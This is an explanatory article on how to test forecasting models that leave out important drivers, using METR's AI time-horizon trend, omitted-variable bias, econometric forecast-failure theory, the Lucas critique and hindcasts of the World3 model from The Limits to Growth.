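# Testing Forecasting Models That Leave Out Important Drivers

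## Models, drivers and the tests they face

A forecasting model is a simplified description of a system, in words, equations or computer code, that people use to estimate what the system will do next. Models of large, slow systems such as the climate, a national economy or a technology are always incomplete, because modellers lack data on some causes, judge others too small to matter and overlook the rest. Critics often argue that one of these missing causes makes a forecast worthless. Whether they are right depends on the cause and the forecast, and researchers in several fields have developed ways to check.

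### A trend line and its critics

A simple example comes from artificial intelligence (AI), where METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures how long a task an AI system can complete on its own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and ran AI systems on the same tasks. They estimated each system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes half the time. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3, from 2025, reached 110 minutes. They then plotted the logarithm of the horizon against each system's release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope corresponds to a doubling every 207 days. If the line is extended, it reaches, between mid-2028 and mid-2031, tasks that take a person a working month.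 METR kept adding new systems to the chart until May 2026 (Nguyen and Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026).

The line has no term for computing power (compute). *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) pointed out that compute had grown exponentially over the same years. (Becker is also an author of the METR paper.) If compute drove the rise, slower growth in compute should mean slower growth in the horizon. In the paper's illustrative scenario, month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the plain trend.

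An input is a quantity that the modeller supplies from outside the model, such as the release date in METR's line. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Glossary of Frequently Used Modeling Terms* defines a parameter as a number that stays fixed while the model runs but that the modeller can change between runs. The slope of METR's line is a parameter. Calibration, or tuning, means setting parameters so that the model's output fits known data.

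A driver is a factor that causes the forecast quantity to change. The date is an input but hardly a driver, because it causes nothing. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, compute is an external driver because they take its future path as given from OpenAI's spending projections. Progress in algorithms is an internal driver because the model calculates it from the compute that goes into experiments. Human research labour plausibly affects the pace of progress too, but Whitfill and colleagues include it only in an appendix. It is therefore an omitted driver in the main version of their model, which is the same kind of gap they found in METR's model.

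### What a trend line, a statistical model and a simulation leave out

A trend line leaves out every cause. The date stands in for everything that grew while the data accumulated, such as compute, money or skill in training. Pointing out that the line omits compute is therefore correct but not very informative. It is more useful to ask whether the causes behind the line will keep moving together as they did in the years it covers.

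A statistical model estimates from data how one measured quantity varies with others. In an example from the textbook chapter *Forecasting data and methods*, a forecaster can predict the next hour's electricity demand from past demand alone, or can add temperature, the time of day and the day of the week. In either case, the model's error term includes random variation and the effects of relevant variables that the forecaster left out. Omitted effects do little harm if they behave like noise, but if they vary with a driver in the model, they distort the estimate of that driver's strength. The EPA glossary calls such mistakes "confounding errors" and notes that they are hard to characterise because nobody has recognised the variables behind them.

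A simulation calculates the state of a system in small steps. In a climate model, the steps follow equations for how heat, air and water move. Such a model is mechanistic, meaning that its structure represents the processes at work, while an empirical model takes its structure from observed relationships. EPA's *Environmental Modeling 101*, a training module, advises that when data quality is equal, extrapolation from a mechanistic model often deserves more confidence than extrapolation from an empirical one. The reason is that a physical law may still hold under conditions that no past record contains. But a simulation also has gaps. A process left out of the equations has no effect on the output, and processes finer than the model's grid enter only as averages. Calibration can hide either gap. If modellers tune the remaining parameters until the output matches the record, those parameters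 compensate for the missing driver during the years of the record but may not do so afterwards.

### Three charges and four tests

The complaint that a model "ignores compute" can mean three different things.

- **The driver is absent.** This is true of METR's line, which has no compute term at all.
- **The driver has the wrong future path.** Whitfill and colleagues include compute, but they assume that its growth settles at OpenAI's projected rate for 2029–2030. If the company buys more, the delay they forecast shrinks, and their account of how compute affects the horizon could still be correct.
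- **The driver has the wrong strength.** The same authors treat a given percentage rise in compute as producing the same percentage rise in the horizon at every scale. Their own data level off somewhat at the top end. If that flattening is real, extra compute does less for the largest systems than the model implies.

A model that omits a driver needs a new term, one that assumes the wrong path for a driver needs a better input, and one that misjudges the strength of a driver's effect needs a new parameter estimate. Critics who don't distinguish these errors may demand a new model when a corrected input would be enough. Defenders can also blame the inputs for an error in the model.

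A hindcast mainly tests whether leaving out a factor matters. The modeller runs the model over a past period and compares the output with what happened. If the errors track changes in the missing factor, that is evidence that the omission matters. The test is weak if the factor never departed from its usual course. Kwa and colleagues made a check of this kind when they estimated the 2023–2025 trend without their shortest tasks and found that it agreed with the trend since 2019. Compute grew throughout, so the agreement cannot show whether the trend would hold if that growth slowed.

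An out-of-sample test compares forecasts with data that the modeller did not use to build or calibrate the model. The usual score is skill, the improvement over a simple benchmark such as "no change". The test can help detect a driver with the wrong strength, because a parameter that fits chance patterns in one data set tends to do badly on another. It can also help detect a missing driver when a forecaster scores the model with and without the disputed driver.

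Nguyen and Fithian used held-out data to check how METR converts task length into difficulty. The standard fit treats each doubling of human time as an equal step in difficulty for AI systems. They replaced that straight line with a flexible curve, which predicted success on the held-out data better overall. On the curve, difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This result corrects how strongly task length affects difficulty within METR's measurement. The fit doesn't use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, so their test doesn't show whether the trend will continue.

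Input correction tests whether a projection missed because its assumed inputs were wrong. The analyst takes an old projection, substitutes the inputs that actually occurred and scores it again. The error that disappears came from the inputs, and the rest came from the model or the observations. Forecasters call a forecast ex ante if it uses only what was known beforehand, and ex post if it uses later knowledge of the inputs. The textbook chapter *Forecasting with regression* points out that the two are the same for a time trend. The only input to METR's trend line is the date, which is known in advance, so a miss could not be blamed on wrong inputs.

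A fingerprint is a pattern of change across place, height, time or group that one driver should produce and its rivals should not. Fingerprints help when two candidate drivers rose together and the total change cannot be used to separate their effects. They are the basis for attribution, which estimates how much of a change each driver caused. Whitfill and colleagues looked for a fingerprint within two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share training algorithms but differ in compute. Horizons rose with compute inside each family, which a trend in calendar time would not lead us to expect. They did not consider the evidence decisive, because they had only two families and saw some flattening at the top.

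### Forecasts and conditional projections

Input correction requires a model that has been separated from its assumptions about the future. Climate scientists make this separation by distinguishing predictions from projections. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* reproduces the definitions of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. A climate prediction, or forecast, starts from a particular state of the climate and tries to estimate how it will actually evolve. A climate projection is the climate's simulated response to a scenario of emissions or concentrations. *Climate projection*, a definition page from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that the scenario rests on social, economic and technological assumptions "that may or may not be realized".

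A conditional projection states what will happen if the inputs follow a given path, while an unconditional forecast also predicts that path. For example, if emissions fall well below the scenario and the planet warms less than projected, that alone does not mean the projection failed. The analyst first has to rerun the model with the actual emissions.

This protection is legitimate only when the condition can be checked separately. "If compute grows as OpenAI expects" meets this standard because anyone with the figures can compare the company's spending with its plan. "If the trend continues" can't be checked separately, since the trend breaks in exactly the cases where the forecast misses. Whitfill and colleagues also attach the condition that there is no "software-only singularity", a runaway in which AI improves its own software without needing more hardware. They state this condition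 openly, but it is harder to observe than spending.

### Can anyone verify such a model?

Passing all these tests would still not prove a model true. The best-known explanation of why is in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994). At the time, regulators wanted assurance about computer models, including those of proposed nuclear waste sites, and modellers had begun to describe their work as "verified" or "validated". The paper argues that to verify is to establish truth, which is possible only in a closed system, where nothing outside the stated premises can affect the result. For example, someone who sincerely promises to stay at home tomorrow if it rains may still be called away by a death in the family, because the promise is incomplete and does not allow for everything that might intervene.

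Models of natural systems are open in this sense. A groundwater model needs values for rock properties that nobody has measured everywhere, it averages over flow at the scale of pores, and its observations depend on assumptions about instruments. When a prediction fails, the modeller may be unable to tell whether the main idea or one of these auxiliary assumptions is at fault. A successful prediction is in some ways worse, because different models can produce the same output, and two errors can cancel and make a faulty model look correct. A correct model would fit the data, but concluding from a fit that the model is correct is the fallacy of affirming the consequent.

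Oreskes and colleagues were also sceptical of the common safeguard of calibrating a model on one part of the data and "verifying" it on the other. They observed that the model usually fits the second part poorly, so the modellers adjust the parameters again and the test becomes more calibration. They cited a review of five post-audits, studies that compare old forecasts with what later happened, in which none of the models had predicted accurately. The typical causes were a mistaken conception of the system or a change the modellers had not anticipated, such as a change in climate. Five cases are a small sample, but they show that a model can match past data well and still forecast badly.

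Models can still be confirmed by degrees. More numerous and more varied successes make it more probable that a model's conception is sound, but they never establish it. The three authors concluded that "the primary value of models is heuristic", as guides to further study. Ecologists continued to disagree about validation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some called it essential and others called it impossible. Official guidance moved some way towards the critics. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) prefers the word "corroboration", because it implies that a model is useful, not that it is true.

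The argument is weaker than it looks when used against a particular forecast, though. Oreskes and colleagues accept that nobody can verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind, so a critic who rejects a climate projection because its model is unverified has given an equally good reason to reject every rival projection, including the critic's own.

The philosopher Wendy Parker replies that even confirmation is aimed at the wrong claim. Modellers simplify on purpose, so they usually know from the start that the model as a whole is false, and gathering support for its truth makes little sense. It is also risky, because a good fit in one respect can lead people to trust outputs that the fit does not support. Parker proposes testing the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a stated purpose. In the more demanding version, this means that a given kind of user, working with a given method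 in given circumstances, is very likely to achieve the purpose with it. In *Model Evaluation*, Parker (2024) discusses this conception of quality alongside others, such as accurate and comprehensive representation, and warns that the choice affects what evaluators have to examine.

On this view, whether an omission is a defect depends on what the model is used for. A climate model without ocean currents cannot show how currents will respond to greenhouse gases, but it may be adequate for another question. Errors that cancel each other out are also tolerable if they do so reliably in the intended use. Climate scientists already work this way to some extent. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), theyיgave less weight to or excluded some models from CMIP6, a recent international generation of climate models, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some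 other variables.

Evaluators may often be unable to tell whether a model is adequate for its purpose, especially when that purpose is to make numerical predictions decades ahead. Parker suggests looking for a less ambitious purpose that the evidence can support, such as showing which outcomes are possible. That is sensible, but it lets a model's defenders switch to a less ambitious purpose after a forecast fails, so the purpose has to be recorded before the result is known.

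Whether METR's line is adequate depends on what it is used for. It may be adequate for forecasting next year's horizon if compute keeps growing at its past rate, and a critic of that use would have to show that the line gives wrong answers, not just that it leaves out compute. However good its record, the line cannot be used to predict what would happen if compute growth halved, because it has no term for compute. Evaluators can also test a forecast for next year directly within a year. For a forecast about month-long tasks in 2033, they have only indirect evidence and must judge how far success under past conditions carries over to conditions outside the record.

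## When leaving out a driver spoils a forecast

METR's trend line has no term for compute, but its fitted slope includes whatever growth in compute contributed to the trend. The algebra of regression, the standard method of fitting such lines to data, shows how one quantity stands in for another and when it stops being a reliable substitute.

### How one driver picks up another's weight

Suppose that an outcome y depends on two drivers, x and z:

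y = a·x + b·z

The weights a and b measure how strongly each driver acts. A modeller who has no data on z, or never thought of it, fits a model with x alone. To find the weight that x then receives, write z as d·x plus a remainder unrelated to x. Here d is the slope of z on x, meaning the average change in z that goes with a one-unit change in x. Substituting this into the equation gives

y = (a + b·d)·x + b·(remainder)

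so the fitted weight on x is a + b·d instead of a. Statisticians call the extra term, b·d, omitted-variable bias. It is zero if z has no effect on y or if z does not move with x. The remainder joins the model's error term.

"Bias" is a misleading name for someone who only wants a forecast. Let x and z each grow by 1 unit a year, with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4. Then d is 1, and the short model, the one without z, has a weight of 1.0 on x. It forecasts that y will grow by 1 a year, which is correct as long as x and z keep growing together. The table shows the growth of y over five years in this case and three others.

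| Over the next five years | Forecast from the short model | True growth of y |
|---|---|---|
| x and z both grow by 1 a year | 5 | 5 |
| x grows by 1 a year, z stops growing | 5 | 3 |
| A policy halves the growth of x, z grows as before | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| The growth of x and z halves together | 2.5 | 2.5 |

In every row, the true growth minus the forecast equals b·(change in z − d·change in x). The term in parentheses is how far z departs from its usual relation to x. When z stops growing, for example, the error is 0.4 × (0 − 5), or −2. When both drivers slow down together, the term is zero, so the short model forecasts growth correctly despite a large change in conditions, even though it omits z.

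The policy case matters most for anyone who gives advice. The short model implies growth of 0.5 a year, but the true figure is 0.7. Over five years the policy lowers y by 1.5, while the model predicts a reduction of 2.5. Suppose a chain of shops had an advertising budget that had always grown with the local population. Its managers could forecast sales from the budget for years without trouble. But if they used the same model to estimate the sales lost from a cut in advertising, they would overestimate the loss, because the weight on advertising includes sales that came from population growth. An omission can therefore be harmless for forecasting and still ruin advice about interventions. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, criticised the widespread assumption that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. The shops' model is the opposite case, because it predicts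 well but explains badly.

Adding z to the model would not have helped in this example. Because x and z moved in lockstep, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit the record no better than weights of 1.0 and 0, or 0.2 and 0.8. To separate the effects of the two drivers, the modeller needs data from a period when they moved differently, or evidence from elsewhere, such as an experiment or a physical law.

### Shifts in average levels

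The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry developed a theory of forecast errors for economies that change without warning and models that are wrong in unknown ways. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, Clements and Hendry (2008) define forecast failure as accuracy significantly worse than expected from the model's past fit or earlier forecasting record. They argue that omitting a driver cannot cause such failure by itself. The missing driver's fluctuations already affected the outcome during the years of the record, so their effects are part of the errors the modeller measured then. If conditions stay the same, later errors will on average be no larger. In *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, Hendry (2017) points out that incomplete information does not bias forecasts in a stable world, so they will also be right on average.

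This argument depends partly on how Clements and Hendry define forecast failure. A model without an important driver may forecast badly from the start, and they would call its forecasts poor but not a failure. When a model that used to forecast well suddenly does badly, their result implies that the missing driver alone can't explain it and that something must also have changed.

The most damaging change is a location shift, or level shift, which the Economics Observatory, a British website that answers questions about the economy, explains as an unexpected change in the average value of the data. Suppose that z fluctuates around 10 and has a weight of 0.4. A model without z still includes z's average contribution of 4 in its fitted constant, and the fluctuations produce errors in both directions. If the average of z then rises to 15, the forecasts are too low by 2 on average, period after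 period, until someone changes the model. For quantities that trend upwards, the same applies to average growth. In the table, the case in which z stops growing is a fall in its average growth from 1 to 0.

Hendry and Mizon (2011), in *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy*, calculated how much of a forecast failure is due to omitting a driver. They compared a model that leaves out z with one that includes z and uses its known future values. The models' average errors differ by z's weight times the shift in its mean, which is 0.4 × 5 in the example. If the mean does not shift, the omission makes individual forecasts less precise but does not add to the average error. The result also holds for forecasts several periods ahead.

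In practice nobody knows the future values of z, so a forecaster who includes it has to forecast it too. Hendry and Mizon show that including z reduces the error on average only if the forecast of z is closer to z's new mean than the old mean is. A forecaster who expects z to stay at 10 makes the same error of 2 as one who leaves z out. Forecasting 13 reduces the error to 0.8, and forecasting 4 raises it to 4.4. So when a critic asks modellers to add a driver, doing so will improve the forecast only if someone can foresee at least part of the driver's shift.

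Simulations show that a model's other defects may matter little. Hendry and Mizon (2012), in *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models*, generated artificial series in which each value depended on a constant, 0.8 times the previous value, and a fluctuating driver. When they left out the driver, the forecasts became clearly less accurate but stayed within their expected range. They then halved the dependence on the previous value for five periods. With a constant of zero, this had little effect on the forecasts, whether or not the model included the driver. With a constant of 10, the same change cut the long-run average from 50 to about 17, and the forecasts failed badly even though the model included the driver and used its true future values.

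In another run they left out the driver, halved the dependence on the past and raised the constant from 10 to 50. These changes offset each other, so the long-run average stayed at 100 and the forecasts held up. Each graph comes from a single random draw, but the algebra behind it applies to all models whose forecasts return to a fixed average, which include most models in economic forecasting. Hendry (2000) had already reached the same ranking of causes in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, without assuming a particular model.

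Clements and Hendry describe a British forecasting model that failed after a driver it left out changed. The model related M1, a narrow measure of money that consists mainly of cash and current accounts, to income, inflation and a market interest rate. Its equation for money had been stable for almost a decade. It left out the interest that people earned on M1 itself, which had been zero until a legal change in 1984 led banks to offer interest on current accounts. People then gave up much less interest by holding money, and they held more of it. The modellers had estimated the equation on data from 1964 to mid-1985. Over the next four years, its quarter-ahead forecasts were for real M1 to fall, but real M1 rose at the fastest rate on record. Nearly all the outcomes were outside the 95% forecast intervals.

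The missing interest rate had been constant for almost the whole record, which therefore contained hardly any information about its effect. Clements and Hendry conclude that when a failure comes from a shift in the forecast period, no test on earlier data could have revealed it. Critics cannot estimate the driver's strength from such a record either, so they need other evidence. In the M1 case, economic theory could have supplied it, since the model already had a term for the interest people gave up by holding money.

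Whether such an episode counts as a structural break (a lasting change in the relations or average levels behind a model) depends partly on the model. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, show this with a series whose parameters change at a known date. A model with constant parameters breaks at that date, but adding terms for the change prevents the break. Similarly, the M1 model might not have broken down if it had included the new interest rate.

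### Repairs that do not need the missing driver

A forecaster can recover from a level shift without finding out what caused it. One way is to forecast changes instead of levels, so that the old average drops out of the calculation. When Clements and Hendry rewrote the M1 model this way, keeping the same estimated parameters, the one-sided errors disappeared. Another method, intercept correction, adds the model's recent error to its next forecast. It works similarly and partly corrected the M1 forecasts.

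The failure to forecast the inflation of 2021 is a recent example. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) examines it with a standard model that predicts inflation from its own history. Adding the forecast errors of 1978–1979 to the model's forecasts, or re-estimating the model on data from 1973 to 1980, closed a substantial part of the gap between forecast and actual inflation. Neither correction added a new driver, and the study attributes the failure mainly to the make-up of the sample on which forecasters had estimated their models. However, the evidence is retrospective, and the late 1970s are easier to pick out as the right comparison now than before inflation rose.

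These repairs can make forecasts less accurate when there is no break. In Hendry and Mizon's simulations, a differenced model had a typical error of 1.0 in a period without a break, compared with 0.87 for the correctly specified model. But when they forecast British GDP through the 2008 crisis, the differenced version roughly halved the typical error over the first five quarters.

The repairs also work only for someone who keeps issuing new forecasts. Clements and Hendry cite a comparison with the model of Norway's central bank. When each method forecast 12 quarters in a single run, the bank's model was the most accurate and a simple device based on changes in growth was the least. When the evaluators split the same period into three parts and restarted each method at the beginning of each part, the simple device was the most accurate. A forecast made today for 2050 can't be restarted, so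 it will contain the full error from any shift the forecaster fails to anticipate.

### When the policy itself causes the break

In the table, the policy changed x and left everything else alone. But people often react to a policy, and their reaction can change the estimated relation between two economic variables that the policy was meant to exploit. This point is known as the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who made it in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). The blog post *The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013) notes that Lucas acknowledged the point was not entirely new. He was building on an argument by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps about inflation and unemployment.

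That argument fits the omitted-variable formula. Suppose that unemployment falls by half a percentage point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. Inflation (x) then has a weight of −0.5 and expected inflation (z) has a weight of +0.5. In a period when inflation fluctuates unpredictably around 2% and people always expect 2%, expectations do not move with inflation, so d is 0. A model that omits expectations then has a weight of −0.5 on inflation, which is correct for a surprise.

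A government that uses the model to choose a combination of inflation and unemployment might decide to hold inflation at 6%, expecting unemployment to fall by 2 points. Once people understand the policy, they expect 6% inflation. Expectations now rise one for one with inflation, so d becomes 1 and the total effect is −0.5 + 0.5, which is zero. The government ends up with higher inflation and the old rate of unemployment. The forecast fails because the new policy changes expectations, which the model leaves out. Under the old policy, expectations did not move, so the omission did no harm and past data contained no sign of a problem.

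Lucas's own claim was broader. The equations of an economic model summarise decisions that people made under one set of policies, and people who face different policies will make different decisions. Any of the model's parameters may therefore change, even those on drivers that the modeller included.

One response is to include expectations as a driver inside the model. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes how, in standard practice, the policy rule may change while expectations do not respond as economic theory predicts. It proposes a way of simulating existing models in which people form their expectations rationally, and applies it to two American models to study different policies of constant money growth. This adds the missing driver, but the results now depend on an assumption about how people form expectations. Clements and Hendry give a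 reason to doubt that assumption. If average levels shift without warning, people who base their expectations on the past will make the same errors as the econometricians, and after a few mistakes they may do better with a crude rule such as "same as last period".

Economists have also disagreed about how much the critique matters in practice. Keynesian economists questioned whether it explained the joint rise of inflation and unemployment in the 1970s. They tried to measure how far changes in policy had altered behaviour, and generally looked for the explanation elsewhere. Measuring the effect seems the right approach, because the critique shows that a relation may change but not by how much. The critique also does not count against forecasts that assume unchanged policy, or against relations that do not depend on anyone's decisions. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation in the same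 way whatever governments do, although the amount people emit depends on policy.

A model's forecasting record is therefore a limited guide for policymakers. According to Clements and Hendry, some changes in the relations between variables have no noticeable effect on forecasts but still lead to serious policy mistakes, because the policymaker relies on a response that no longer exists. A model can also forecast very badly after a level shift and still correctly estimate what a policy would do.

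### When leaving out a driver improves the forecast

Leaving out a driver that affects the outcome sometimes makes a forecast more accurate. The forecaster has to estimate the driver's weight, and with little data the estimate may be so inaccurate that it adds more error than including the driver removes.

The trade-off has an exact form in a simple case. Suppose that x and z fluctuate around fixed averages, each with a variance of 1, and that their correlation is r. Let s² be the variance of the random noise in y, and T the number of observations. Leaving out z adds b²(1 − r²) to the average squared forecast error. The factor 1 − r² is there because x already stands in for the part of z that moves with it. Including z adds about s²/T, the cost of estimating one more weight. The forecaster should therefore keep z only if

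T·b²·(1 − r²)/s² > 1

In *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2018) state this condition in terms of a driver's "non-centrality", which must exceed one. They define its square as the expression on the left. The non-centrality is roughly the value one would expect for the driver's t-statistic, the usual measure of statistical significance.

If b is again 0.4, with r = 0.9 and s² = 1, the expression is 0.76 with 25 observations, so the forecaster should leave z out. With 100 observations it is 3.04 and z belongs in the model, although z has the same effect in both cases. This matters in practice for forecasters of slow systems, who often have only a few decades of annual data. But the choice usually has little effect on accuracy. With 25 observations, leaving out z adds 0.03 to the average squared error and including it adds 0.04, while the noise alone contributes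 1.

This threshold is lower than the t-statistic of about 2 that many researchers use, so they drop too many variables. Castle and colleagues find that the condition still applies in settings with structural breaks, which supports keeping weaker variables than convention allows. They also warn that irrelevant variables can make forecasts worse if their levels shift. In the simulations for *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, when only irrelevant variables shifted, the outcome did not change, and each extra variable in the model pushed the forecasts further from it. When the relevant variables shifted, including a few irrelevant ones did little harm by comparison. If the forecaster also had to predict the drivers and did not foresee the shift, the choice of variables made almost no difference.

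Adding more causes to a model does not guarantee a better forecast. The best-known example is exchange-rate models, which have often done worse than a forecast of no change. A modeller can reasonably defend leaving out z by showing that there are too few data to estimate its effect, but this defence holds only while z keeps its usual relation to the included drivers. If z is about to shift, leaving it out could cause a far larger error than estimating its weight would, and a rough value for b from outside the record may be better than an implicit value of zero.

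### What a critic has to show

Leaving out a driver causes a forecast error of b·(change in z − d·change in x), so a critic who wants to overturn the forecast needs evidence about b, d, and the changes in z and x.

The weight b has to be large enough to matter. A good way to judge this is to compare the likely error with the forecast's stated margin. An omission that could move the result by 0.2 matters little if the margin is 3 either way. When z has hardly varied in the past, or has always moved with x, the estimate of b has to come from experiments, theory or cases outside the record.

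The critic also needs a reason to expect that z will stop moving with the included drivers before the forecast date. A change in the law, a physical limit or a published budget can provide one, but a general remark that conditions may change is not enough. Whitfill and colleagues met this requirement with OpenAI's spending projections.

Finally, the critic has to work out whether the omission makes the forecast too high or too low, because the same omission can do either. In the table, the model lacked the same driver in both cases, but its forecast was too high when z stopped growing and too low when the policy slowed x. Omissions can also offset one another, as some did in early climate models, so correcting only one may make the forecast worse.

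A critic who expects the omitted driver z to stop moving with x as it did before, but cannot tell in which direction it will depart, can argue for a wider margin of error but not for a higher or lower forecast. This is still useful, because standard forecast intervals allow for random noise and estimation error but not for unexpected shifts in level. If z keeps moving with x as before, there is no case for a wider margin either, because the fitted weight on x and the measured errors already include z's effect.

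## Hindcasts and the World3 model

A hindcast, which runs a model over past years, can expose a missing driver only if that driver departed from its usual course during those years. World3, the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth* (1972), is a useful case because economists immediately objected that it had no prices, and other researchers have since compared its output with about fifty years of data.

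### How to run a hindcast

The modeller begins with starting values, which describe the system in the first year of the run. World3 starts in 1900, so its starting values include that year's population. Next the modeller supplies historical inputs, the actual figures for the external drivers. A climate hindcast needs many of these, such as past emissions, but World3 needs few because it calculates births, deaths, industrial output and pollution internally. Its external inputs are mostly fixed settings, such as the number of children people want.

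The modeller then splits the record into a calibration window and a comparison window, keeps the parameters fixed in the comparison window, and counts any mismatch there as error. The team that built World3 calibrated it on 1900–1970, which leaves the years after 1970 for comparison.

The last choice is the error measure. Suppose the observed values are 100, 110 and 120 at three successive dates, and the model gives 100, 115 and 130. The model's final value is 8% too high, but its latest increase is 15 instead of 10, which is 50% too fast. A third measure, the normalised root mean square deviation, covers the whole window. It is the square root of the average squared difference, divided by the average observed value, and here it is 6%. The same run can therefore look good or bad depending on the measure. Errors in the rate of change give earlier warning that a model is going wrong, but they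 become very large when the observed quantity hardly moves, because the observed change is the denominator.

### Can the same data calibrate and confirm a model?

World3 broadly reproduces historical trends from 1900 to 1970. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, did not count this as evidence for the model, because the modellers had calibrated it on data from those years. A modeller who can adjust dozens of parameters can match most smooth curves, even if the model's structure is wrong. Many scientists therefore follow a rule against "double counting", or using the same data both to calibrate a model and to confirm it.

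The philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl disputed this rule in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013), arguing that the same data may sometimes be used both to calibrate a model and to confirm it. On their Bayesian account, data support one model over another if the data are more probable under the first model.

Suppose two models each have one parameter with ten equally plausible settings, and the record could have shown any of ten patterns. In the first model, every setting produces a different pattern, so one of them will fit whatever happens. In the second, eight of the ten settings produce the pattern that occurred. Both models fit perfectly after calibration, but the observed pattern had a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.8 under the second, so the data favour the second by eight to one. The data also show which settings to use.

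The example also shows why a good fit is weak evidence on its own. The strength of the evidence depends on how easily the model could have fitted different data, which an evaluator cannot tell from the calibrated run. The evaluator also needs a rival model and a judgement of which parameter values were plausible before calibration.

### What World3 contains and what it leaves out

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built World3 for the Club of Rome, an international group that had commissioned a study of the world's long-term problems. The simulation runs from 1900 to 2100 and treats the world as a single region with five linked subsystems: population, industry, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. Two feedbacks produce growth. More people have more children, and more industrial capital yields more output to reinvest. Other feedbacks limit growth,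 often after a delay. Pollution, for example, may take decades to reduce harvests and life expectancy.

In the basic scenario, the "standard run", resources are the limit that matters most. As long as more than about half of the original stock remains, extraction takes 5% of industrial capital. When only a quarter remains, it takes 60%. Industry can then no longer replace its worn-out machines, and farms and health services decline too. The standard run keeps the parameters at values typical of 1900–1970. Output per head falls steeply from about 2015, the death rate rises from about 2020 and population falls from about 2030, according to Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*

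The MIT team published twelve scenarios and described them as tendencies, not exact predictions. Some critics nevertheless judged the book on the false claim that it had predicted the exhaustion of resources or a general collapse before 2000, and the United Nations Environment Programme repeated that claim in 2002. As Turner pointed out, the world economy is still growing in 2000 in every scenario.

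A more serious criticism was that World3 contains no prices, which the economists Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow considered a fatal flaw. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so buyers use less of it or switch to something else, and mining companies look for new deposits and better methods. William Nordhaus, another economist, complained in 1973 that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies". His main target was World Dynamics, an earlier book by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester, whose model was the forerunner of World3.

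*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis, rejects Nordhaus's complaint. The modellers did use historical data to set numerical values, although they did not estimate the equations statistically. Forrester and his colleagues also replied that Nordhaus had judged single equations, when the model's behaviour comes from their interaction. That is a fair answer to criticism of individual equations, but it doesn't answer the criticism about prices, because a feedback missing from the model cannot take part in any interaction.

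*Computation and the Human Predicament*, in American Scientist, describes *Models of Doom*, a 1973 book by a group at the University of Sussex, as the most carefully argued rebuttal. According to the blogger eoinaldo's summary in *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, the Sussex group found that the modellers had guessed many parameters, that small changes in them altered the results a great deal, and that no adaptive feedback in the model could prevent a collapse.

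The critics' three complaints, about prices, substitution and technical progress, differ in strength. Prices are clearly an omitted driver. Substitution is harder to judge, because World3 combines all minerals and fuels into one stock. That stock represents their total if users can replace any resource with any other, and the scarcest resource if they cannot.

World3 included technical progress from the start, as an external driver. In the "comprehensive technology" scenario of 1972, resources are practically unlimited, industry recycles 75% of materials, pollution falls to a quarter of its 1970 rate and crop yields double. Collapse still occurs, but late in the 21st century. When the MIT team updated World3 in 1992, they made technology internal, so that it responds to goals such as a desired level of pollution. The disagreement is about how fast technology can advance and what it will cost.

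### Running the model backwards, or from an earlier date

The Sussex group also ran the models backwards in time and got unrealistic results for the past. Turner correctly replies that a model need not run backwards to run forwards properly. For example, if the difference between a cup of coffee's temperature and room temperature halves every ten minutes, after 80 minutes it is 1/256 of what it was. Working backwards from a thermometer reading that is off by 0.1 degrees would then give a starting temperature that is off by more than 25 degrees, even with a perfect law of cooling. Errors can grow in the same way when any model in which initial differences fade over time is run backwards.

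A forward run from an earlier date is a fairer test. According to eoinaldo, the Sussex critics found that a run started in 1850 instead of 1900 shows a collapse in 1970. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out that runs started in 1600 or 1800 also end in collapse about a century later. None of these collapses happened. eoinaldo reports the results second-hand and doesn't give the starting values, which could change the results a lot.

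A defender can also reasonably object that parameters from 1900–1970 don't describe the world of 1800. But the same objection applies to the standard run, which keeps those parameters until 2100. If new technologies and institutions changed the economy's basic relations during the 19th century, they could do so again in the 21st.

### Turner's comparisons with data after 1970

Turner compared the published curves for three scenarios with data for 1970–2000. The third scenario, "stabilised world", adds social policies, including two-child families and a preference for services over goods, to the new technology. He scaled most of the data to equal the model's value in 1970, so the differences in the table arose over the following thirty years. A range in the table means that he used several data series or estimates.

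| Model's difference from the data in 2000 | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per head | −5% | +100% | +25% |
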